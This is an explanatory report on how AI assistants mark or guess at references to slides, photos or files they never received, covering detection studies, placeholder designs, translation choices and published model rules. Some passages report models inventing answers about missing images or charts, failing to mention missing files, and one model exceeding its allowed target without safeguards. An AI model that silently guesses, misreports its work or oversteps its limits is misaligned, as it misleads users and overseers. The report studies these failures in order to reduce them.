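| Method | Ranking pictures | Finding shared pictures |
|---|---|---|
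| Trained model, current message only | 0.863 | 0.930 |
| Trained model, with up to 19 earlier messages | 0.902 | 0.940 |
| The same, but trained on the other task | 0.780 | 0.865 |
| Simple program that marks most noun phrases | 0.535 | 0.465 |

These are good scores for a small model, but the dialogues were unusually easy. About 60 percent of the messages mentioned a picture, because people were there to discuss the pictures. Willemsen and Skantze expect many more false alarms in ordinary conversation. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 phrases in a meeting refer to something on a slide, and that a detector finds 18 of them but also marks 3 percent of the rest. It would mark about 29 phrases wrongly and only 18 correctly.

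The participants also typed their messages and couldn't see each other's screens, so they had to describe the pictures instead of pointing at one and saying "this one". The scores therefore don't show how well a model would detect phrases that depend on a gesture. Short words caused trouble even when no gestures were involved. Without earlier messages, the model missed the "it" in both "let's go for it" and "let's do it", and adding those messages fixed only the first.

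### Does the text settle it, and does it matter?

A phrase can refer to something visible and still need no mark. "The brown dog with the ball" may be all a reader needs. For the second step, a useful model is Claimify, a program that extracts factual claims from text so that a fact-checker can verify them. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe how it handles a sentence like "They will update the policy next year":

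1. A language model picks out the words whose referents are unclear, here "they", "the policy" and "next year".
2. It judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on the right interpretation, given the context.
3. If they would, it rewrites the sentence to make the meaning clear.
4. If they wouldn't, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it.

Discarding the sentence is reasonable for a fact-checker, which has plenty of other claims to check. In minutes, it would delete the action item.

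The agreement test can also fail when the referent is missing. If the transcript mentions only the pilot, most readers might agree that "this one" is the pilot, and they could all be wrong. A stricter test would be whether the text supplies every referent the expression needs. "This one" and "that one" need two, so a transcript that has mentioned only one item doesn't settle what they refer to. Metropolitansky and Larson leave it to future work to measure how accurately Claimify detects unclear references, so there is little evidence on how well models detect them.

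They do offer a good test for the third step. Missing context matters only if adding it would change the fact-checker's verdict. "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" doesn't name the court, but only one court could be meant. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but Smith was talking about electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find Smith opposing regulation of something else and wrongly call the claim false.

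An assistant that lacks the context can test whether a gap matters by filling it in two different ways and checking whether the reader would act differently. If "this one" could mean the pilot or the budget, the reader would move a different item in each case, so the gap matters. Whether "we" means five people or six makes no difference to the task. But the assistant can't foresee every use of the minutes, which is one reason to keep the speaker's words even when a gap seems unimportant.

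### Forms of mark

Suppose that a patient says "it hurts here" and an ambient scribe has only the sound. It could mark the missing location in any of these ways:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| The speaker's words | Patient reports that it hurts "here". |
| A bracketed placeholder | Patient reports pain in [INSERT location]. |
| A labelled empty field | Location of pain: not stated |
| A note naming the missing source | Location of pain not identified. The patient said "here", and the scribe had only sound. The examining doctor can add it. |

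Keeping the speaker's words is the simplest option and adds nothing that could be wrong. *ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a memory system for AI assistants. The system turns each conversation into a list of facts that should make sense by themselves, so it normally replaces a phrase like "that one" with the name of the thing. If the conversation doesn't settle the reference, the model is instructed to "preserve the original wording rather than guessing". Similarly, the system puts a date next to "last Tuesday" when it can work one out, and leaves unclear time expressions as they are.

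ContextFact keeps the original wording along with a link to where it came from, which makes the wording much more useful. A stored memory that reads "wants to move this one" means little a year later, but a program that can reopen the conversation might find what "this one" referred to. Without a link or a label, a program might also connect "this one" with whatever the next memory is about. Huang and colleagues tested how the system divides up facts, handles dates and tracks people and things across conversations, but not how much the instruction about unclear references helps.

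Placeholders are harder to overlook. Draft One, a product that drafts police reports from body camera audio, adds an "[INSERT]" statement where the audio lacks necessary information. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025), an officer can click on the statement to select all of it and replace it, and gets an error message when trying to submit a report that still contains one. Someone therefore has to deal with the gap before the report goes any further.

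But a placeholder doesn't always show that something is missing. In a sample report in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, one passage has three sentences about a traffic stop and five placeholders. One is for "any additional actions taken after the warning was given", but there may not have been any. This placeholder is a reminder of what such reports often contain. When someone says "it hurts here", the scribe has evidence that a location exists, and the mark should make that clear.

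Brackets can also be confusing because people use them for different things. Claimify puts inferred details in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A reader who sees "[the pilot]" in an action item can't tell whether somebody confirmed it or the assistant guessed. Writing "[probably the pilot]" or "[item not identified]" avoids this.

A labelled field suits databases, because a program can search for it. A blank field could mean that nobody mentioned the detail, that it doesn't apply, or that the software failed. In the trial with pharmacists, the audio-only scribe mostly recorded unspoken details as missing, which was enough for that task. For a gesture, however, "not identified" is more accurate than "not stated", because the patient did show where it hurt.

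The note takes the most space, but it is the only form that helps the reader fill the gap. It seems worth including when somebody will act on the missing detail.

### Four versions of the action item

The wording makes a big difference in the project meeting example. The assistant has the transcript but not the slides. The transcript also mentions the pilot and the security review. Suppose it names the speaker as Priya. Her sentence is still "Move this one before that one, like we agreed on Tuesday."

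**A silent guess**

> Move the pilot before the security review, as agreed on Tuesday.

A colleague who missed the meeting or a program that updates the project schedule could act on this at once, and neither could tell that the assistant guessed. If it guessed wrong, the pilot is now in the wrong place and nobody has moved the item Priya meant.

**A smooth sentence that hides the gap**

> Reorder the items as agreed on Tuesday.

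This contains no false detail, and it might be enough for someone who was there on Tuesday. Anyone else would assume the slides or Tuesday's notes make clear what "the items" are, and might spend a while looking. A program would file it as a complete task. AHDI's *Verbatim Transcription* (2006), a statement from a US association of medical transcriptionists, warns against much the same thing. When transcribers can't make out a word, they should leave a blank and flag it, and never "close up" the space so that the text looks complete.

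**An over-marked text**

> Move [unclear: edit the slide or change the schedule?] [item not identified] before [item not identified], as [unclear who] agreed on Tuesday [exact date not stated].

Every mark here is accurate, but the reader has to work out that the two unidentified items are the ones to ask about. Once Priya names them, the meaning of "move" will probably be clear too. A program that asked about each mark would send Priya five questions, and Priya might not answer any. AHDI also opposes flagging every minor discrepancy for doctors to review, because this causes backlogs.

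**A useful mark**

> Change the order of two items: "Move this one before that one, like we agreed on Tuesday." [Items not identified. The transcript doesn't name them and the slides weren't available. Priya, who gave the instruction, can say which two.]

A colleague who reads this knows what kind of task it is, what is missing and whom to ask. The quotation may be enough for somebody who remembers the meeting, and it includes the mention of Tuesday, which therefore needs no separate mark.

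For a program, the same information works better in separate fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Change order |
| Item to move | Not identified |
| Item it should come before | Not identified |
| Speaker's words | "Move this one before that one, like we agreed on Tuesday." |
| Missing source | Slides |
| Who can say | Priya |

The program could hold the task until both items have names, send Priya one question, or try again if somebody uploads the slides. It can do any of these only if its designers allowed "not identified" as a value. If the form requires a real item in each field, the assistant has to guess or leave the task out.

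### When the language forces a choice

A translator can't always leave a gap as it is. In French, "this one" is *celui-ci* for a masculine noun such as *projet* and *celle-ci* for a feminine noun such as *tâche*, so a translation of Priya's sentence could add a guess about the item that the English didn't contain. For things, a translator can avoid the guess by using *ceci*, which doesn't change with gender. The choice is often harder to avoid when the word refers to a person.

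When translating English that gives no clue to a person's gender, models tend to choose the masculine. *ConGA* (2026) found this in both models it tested. Such translations are also hard to score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) points out that no single gender is correct when the source is ambiguous, and that the languages it studied rarely use a neutral grammatical gender for people.

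A model can often reword a sentence to avoid guessing. *Translate With Care* (2025) gives an example in Azerbaijani, whose pronoun *o* can mean "he" or "she". After a sentence about Pauline and Atif, the text uses *o* to describe one of them as kind. An English "she" would point to Pauline, so the paper gives "One is compassionate and kind" as the correct translation. Here the text names both people, but the same wording would work if the person were missing from the text.

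In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) tested whether five open-weight models could reword this way when translating from English into Italian, Spanish, German and Greek. The models had to label each sentence as gendered or neutral, then translate it accordingly. A neutral Italian translation of "pensioners", for example, is *le persone pensionate* ("pensioned people") instead of the masculine *i pensionati*.

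The models were good at labelling the sentences but much worse at translating them. Even after labelling a sentence neutral, they often used gendered forms, and for some models and languages the translation matched the label less often than chance. Including the full guidelines in the prompt helped, especially with the larger models. These models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. But the results show that a model can recognise a gap and still fill it in, much as Gemma did when it counted objects in photographs it didn't have.

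Neutral wording can also change the meaning. One of the professional translators who wrote the reference translations turned "Pensioners are in favour" into Spanish as *Hay pensionistas que están a favor*, which means "There are pensioners who are in favour". This avoids a masculine article but weakens the claim.

If no neutral wording is accurate, the translator has to choose a gendered form and should add a note, such as "The English doesn't give the doctor's gender", so that readers know the choice is an assumption. Because subtitles have no room for notes, the translator would have to record the choice in a separate file that few viewers will see.

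Grammatical number can cause the same problem. A Japanese noun usually has the same form for one slide as for several, so an English translator has to choose between "slide" and "slides", or write "slide(s)". None of these studies measured how models handle that choice.

### Do readers take any notice?

One objection to gap marks is that they clutter documents and people learn to ignore them. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. In the study, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Six worked with plain text, and the other 18 saw highlights on possible errors.

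The highlights didn't consistently make the translators faster. Some called them "more of an eye distraction", and most said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The highlights covered 12 to 20 percent of the text, and the translators changed only 20 to 37 percent of what was highlighted. Most of the highlighting therefore required no action, which is likely to teach people to skip it.

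But the researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers. Translators with highlights edited 16 to 20 percent more of these than translators without highlights. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three translators for each type of highlight in each language. Still, the result suggests that marks can help even people who find them annoying and don't notice the benefit.

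A second, more worrying study, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw how uncertain the model was about either the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word.

People who saw word-level marks agreed with the AI 73.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent for those who saw no marks. People who saw marks on each step searched the web to check the answer for 24.7 percent of questions, compared with 34.2 percent. No type of mark made people's final answers significantly more accurate.

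Perhaps the unmarked words looked more trustworthy because others were marked. If gap marks have the same effect, a document that marks some gaps and silently guesses at others could be worse than one with no marks, because readers would take the guesses as confirmed. An assistant that marks gaps therefore has to mark every gap in the details that matter.

A highlight only shows that something may be wrong and leaves the reader to check, whereas a gap mark such as "Items not identified. Ask Priya" gives the reader a definite fact and something to do about it. Villavicencio and colleagues also used uncertainty scores that are often too low when a model is wrong, so their highlights may have reassured people when they shouldn't have.

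Police officers have to deal with Draft One's placeholders in real reports, but the software leaves little evidence of how they do it. An investigation by the digital rights group EFF (2025) found that officers can quickly delete the placeholders instead of filling them in, and that the software doesn't keep the original draft. Without that draft, nobody can check whether an officer deleted a placeholder because nothing had happened or carelessly left out something that had.

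Filling gaps properly also takes time. EFF reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, lost some of the time Draft One saved them because they had to review the drafts and add what they had seen but not said. Leaving out the marks wouldn't avoid this work, since the officers would have to add the same details anyway, but people in a hurry have a reason to delete the marks.

None of these studies tested a mark that names the missing source and the person who can supply it, so there is no direct evidence that readers would act on such a mark. In a small experiment, researchers could give each of the four action items to people who missed the meeting and count how many move the wrong item, ask Priya, or do nothing.

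## What do developers tell their models to do?

Whether a model guesses, asks or marks a gap depends partly on what its developer tells it to do. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of these instructions. They contain a lot of advice about unclear requests but much less about requests that depend on something the model never received.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. When OpenAI announced the newest version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it wrote that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

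According to KIberblick's German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec covers cases where something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly. In these cases, the model should disclose its assumption or ask instead of silently deciding. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays invoices automatically should ask before paying an invoice whose bank details have changed.

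That agent has an easier job than one asked about something it can't see, because it can compare the new details with the old ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. That criticism seems to apply to the bank example. Mowshowitz summarises the advice on ambiguous questions as covering every reading if possible, and otherwise asking or offering a safer alternative.

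A new section of the Spec covers memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. KIberblick reports several rules that affect references to the past:

- The model shouldn't use or mention something merely because it is available.
- It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.
- It shouldn't claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has.

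The first rule addresses the problem that Behnam and colleagues found, where a model brought up old messages because they were in its context. The second would help with the action item from the project meeting. Priya said "Move this one," so "the pilot" would be an inference.

### Chatting, acting and filling in forms

The version from October 2025, since replaced, distinguished answering from acting. When a user's intent was unclear, OpenAI (2025) told the model to "provide a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", and to state assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. An agent that was unsure of the user's goals had to be more cautious and avoid mistakes that would be hard to undo.

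In one of the examples, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. In another, a user wants a business trip to London and tells the model to go ahead and book everything. The model still checks first, in one message that lists its plans. It assumes that the user prefers non-stop flights and has a budget of $4,000, which the user never mentioned.

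The London message combines stated assumptions with a clarifying question, so the user can approve or correct the whole plan in one reply. OpenAI also warned that people who are asked to confirm trivial actions could get used to approving everything, the "approval fatigue" that worries Anthropic.

Both examples have a user who can reply. When a developer's software calls a model through the API, the model can't tell whether anybody else is there, and the output often goes to a program that needs an exact format. An early version of the Model Spec had an "interactive" setting for this. When it was on, the model could ask clarifying questions, and when it was off, the output was supposed to contain only the requested content. Taken literally, that would have ruled out gap marks as well as questions. The only setting in the October 2025 version was a limit on output length, so developers had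 to explain the situation in their own instructions.

The Spec also ranks its rules by how easily other instructions can override them. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline in the February 2025 version. Guidelines are the weakest kind of rule, and context alone can override them. A developer who asks for "one integer, no explanation" may therefore unintentionally override the advice about asking questions.

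"Do not lie" was a stronger, user-level rule in the same list. Under the October 2025 definitions, only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule. So a strict format might excuse an invented answer about a missing chart if the model treats it as a failure to ask, but not if the model treats it as a lie. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 did poorly on missing charts because it prioritized the format instruction, which suggests that the rule against lying had little effect there. The ranking of the rule about questions may have changed since February 2025.

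More recent changes could help with missing images. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* records that an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A question about "this photo" has a false premise if no photo arrived. But the model must notice that the photo is missing before it can apply either rule.

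### Anthropic's instructions for Claude

Anthropic publishes the system prompts (the instructions the model receives at the start of each conversation) for Claude's website and mobile apps. In the October 2025 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic tells the model that in general conversation, it should try to answer an ambiguous request before asking what the user meant. Anthropic also tells it to avoid asking more than one question per reply.

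Anthropic's 2025 prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 don't mention images that a user forgot to attach or references to earlier chats. They do cover news from after the model's training data ends. Anthropic instructs Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for it without asking permission. It instructs Haiku 4.5 to give the latest information it has, warn that things may have changed, and mention that the user can turn on web search. Anthropic updates its prompts periodically, so newer ones may differ.

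These instructions work well because they specify what information the model lacks and what to do about it. A similar instruction for images could be to check whether an image is attached whenever the user mentions one.

Anthropic also published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules in the Model Spec. In principle, a model trained to avoid misleading people has a reason to mention a missing photo even if no rule covers missing photos. But such a broad aim makes it harder to predict what the model will do in a particular case, and harder for a tester to decide whether it followed its instructions.

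### How OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI described a more flexible approach, in which GPT-6 Astra uses context to fill routine gaps and asks a focused question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can ask while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but leaves consequential decisions until the user responds.

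If a model keeps working while it waits for an answer, the user doesn't have to reply at once to keep the job moving. This lowers *c* in the expected-cost calculation, so asking is worthwhile more often.

The agent has to judge correctly which work depends on the reply, though. Suppose a user asks it to "delete the old one" and then email the price list to customers. If "the old one" is last year's price list, the agent shouldn't send the email until it knows which list to delete. An agent that thinks the phrase refers to an old report will treat the two tasks as separate and may send customers the wrong prices while it waits for the reply.

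Since March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to show a plan at the start so that the user can redirect it before it finishes, according to OpenAI's release notes. If the plan names the file the model is going to change, a user who reads it in time can correct a wrong assumption about which file they meant.

### Answering first or asking first?

In 2025, Anthropic clearly instructed its models to answer first. OpenAI's rules for high-stakes actions lean towards asking first, but its October 2025 rule for ordinary conversation also favoured an answer or a safe guess.

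The best argument for answering first is that the answer shows the user how the model understood the request. The user can correct a misunderstanding with one message, which is no more effort than replying to a question, and doesn't have to reply if the model understood correctly. Many unclear requests also have an answer that is useful on any likely reading. For example, someone who asks for "a good pasta recipe" probably doesn't want to answer questions about sauces first.

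This argument relies on the user noticing a wrong guess and being able to undo it. The case for asking first is strongest when either is unlikely. A fluent answer may not show that the model guessed, and if the model has deleted a file, the user's correction may come too late.

Suppose someone asks, "Would this lamp go with a green sofa?" and forgets to attach the photo. A model that follows the instruction to answer first too literally might praise the lamp's warm brass finish, and only then ask about the rest of the room. That answer would be a mirage. A model that asks first would point out that there is no photo and request it, which takes the user a few seconds to fix. But there is also a good way to answer first:

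> No photo came through, so I can't see the lamp. Brass and cream usually go well with green. If you attach the photo, I can tell you whether this one would suit the sofa.

This reply gives the user something useful even if they no longer have the photo. The model has to mention the missing photo first, because a user who reads "Yes, it would look lovely" may not read any further. If the question were "Who made this lamp?", the model would have no general advice to give and should just ask for the photo.

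Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the old one", and the agent can see a folder of reports from March, April and May. If the user means one of the reports, the reference is ambiguous, because March and April are both older than May. Deleting the March report and telling the user afterwards would be reckless if the user can't restore it. The agent can ask "March or April?" in one short message. If the folder has an archive, the agent could also move the March report there and tell the user, much as OpenAI recommends for the promotional emails.

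But perhaps the user means an old price list on the company's website, which they just discussed with a colleague on the phone. Moving the March report to the archive is still easy to undo, but it's no longer a safe guess. The price list is still online, customers may order from it, and the message "I've archived the old one" could lead the user to think it has been dealt with. Being able to undo the agent's action doesn't protect the user from the harm of leaving the intended task undone.

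Asking "March or April?" is better because mentioning reports might alert the user to the misunderstanding. An even better reply would be, "I can see only three reports here. Did you mean one of those, or something else?"

### Where rules for ambiguity go wrong

Several of the published rules are sensible when the referent is somewhere in the input, but give poor advice when it isn't.

An assistant can follow the advice to cover every reading only if it can list the readings. If "it" could be the pilot or the security review, the assistant can explain what would happen in each case. The assistant can't do this for "this one" when the speaker pointed at something on a slide it never saw. An answer that covers both the pilot and the security review may look thorough but still miss the item the speaker meant.

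The October 2025 Spec also told the model to assume that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid trivial questions. This works for the London trip, because most travellers prefer non-stop flights and this one probably does too. But there is no sensible default for "the old one", because the agent can learn very little from which files people usually delete about whether this user meant a report or a price list.

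Another rule in that version was that the model should lean towards assuming the earlier context still matters when a message could be either a follow-up or a change of subject. In most conversations it does, but if the user had been discussing the reports before the phone call, this rule would make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

A rule to ask about ambiguous requests may not apply when the user refers to something the agent never saw. Suppose a user says "the old one" and means a price list, but the agent sees only a folder with an April report and a May report. "The old one" then seems to mean the April report, so the request doesn't look ambiguous and the rule doesn't prompt the agent to ask.

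In October 2025, OpenAI told its model that if it couldn't carry out an instruction, it should say so and then follow the remaining ones. This is the most useful rule for a missing referent, although it wasn't written for that case. It needs no list of possible referents, and it would produce a good set of action items from the project meeting. But it helps only if the model recognises that it can't carry out the instruction, which is harder when the transcript contains a plausible referent.

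A better instruction might be: "Before you answer or ask, check whether you have received what the request refers to. If you haven't, say what is missing, then help with whatever doesn't depend on it." Developers would need to test the exact wording, because Asadi and colleagues' instruction to rely on visual evidence also sounded sensible but raised the mirage rate.

### Do models follow the instructions?

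None of these documents shows how models behave in practice. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 Spec that its released models didn't yet fully follow it, and KIberblick reports the same admission in the new version. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests of how closely models follow the Spec, which they call a "north star".

Honesty and transparency is one of the new Spec's five main values. Less than a month after publishing it, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles such as a missing file. The written rule therefore shouldn't be read as a description of the product. The result doesn't prove that the Spec had no effect, though, since OpenAI may have trained those models largely before the new version was ready.

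OpenAI's account of when Astra asks and when it waits also lacks a success rate. The announcement includes related measurements. In one test, Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent what it could do. In another, with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it was allowed to work on 48 percent of the time when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Both results are encouraging, but neither measures whether a model picks the right referent, since an agent can stay inside the folder it is allowed to change and still delete the wrong file.

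Asadi and colleagues found mirages in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they tested it through the API, where the prompts for Claude's apps don't apply. Their result therefore isn't evidence that the instruction in those prompts to answer first causes mirages. Researchers could measure the instruction's effect by sending one model the same questions, with the images removed, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without it.
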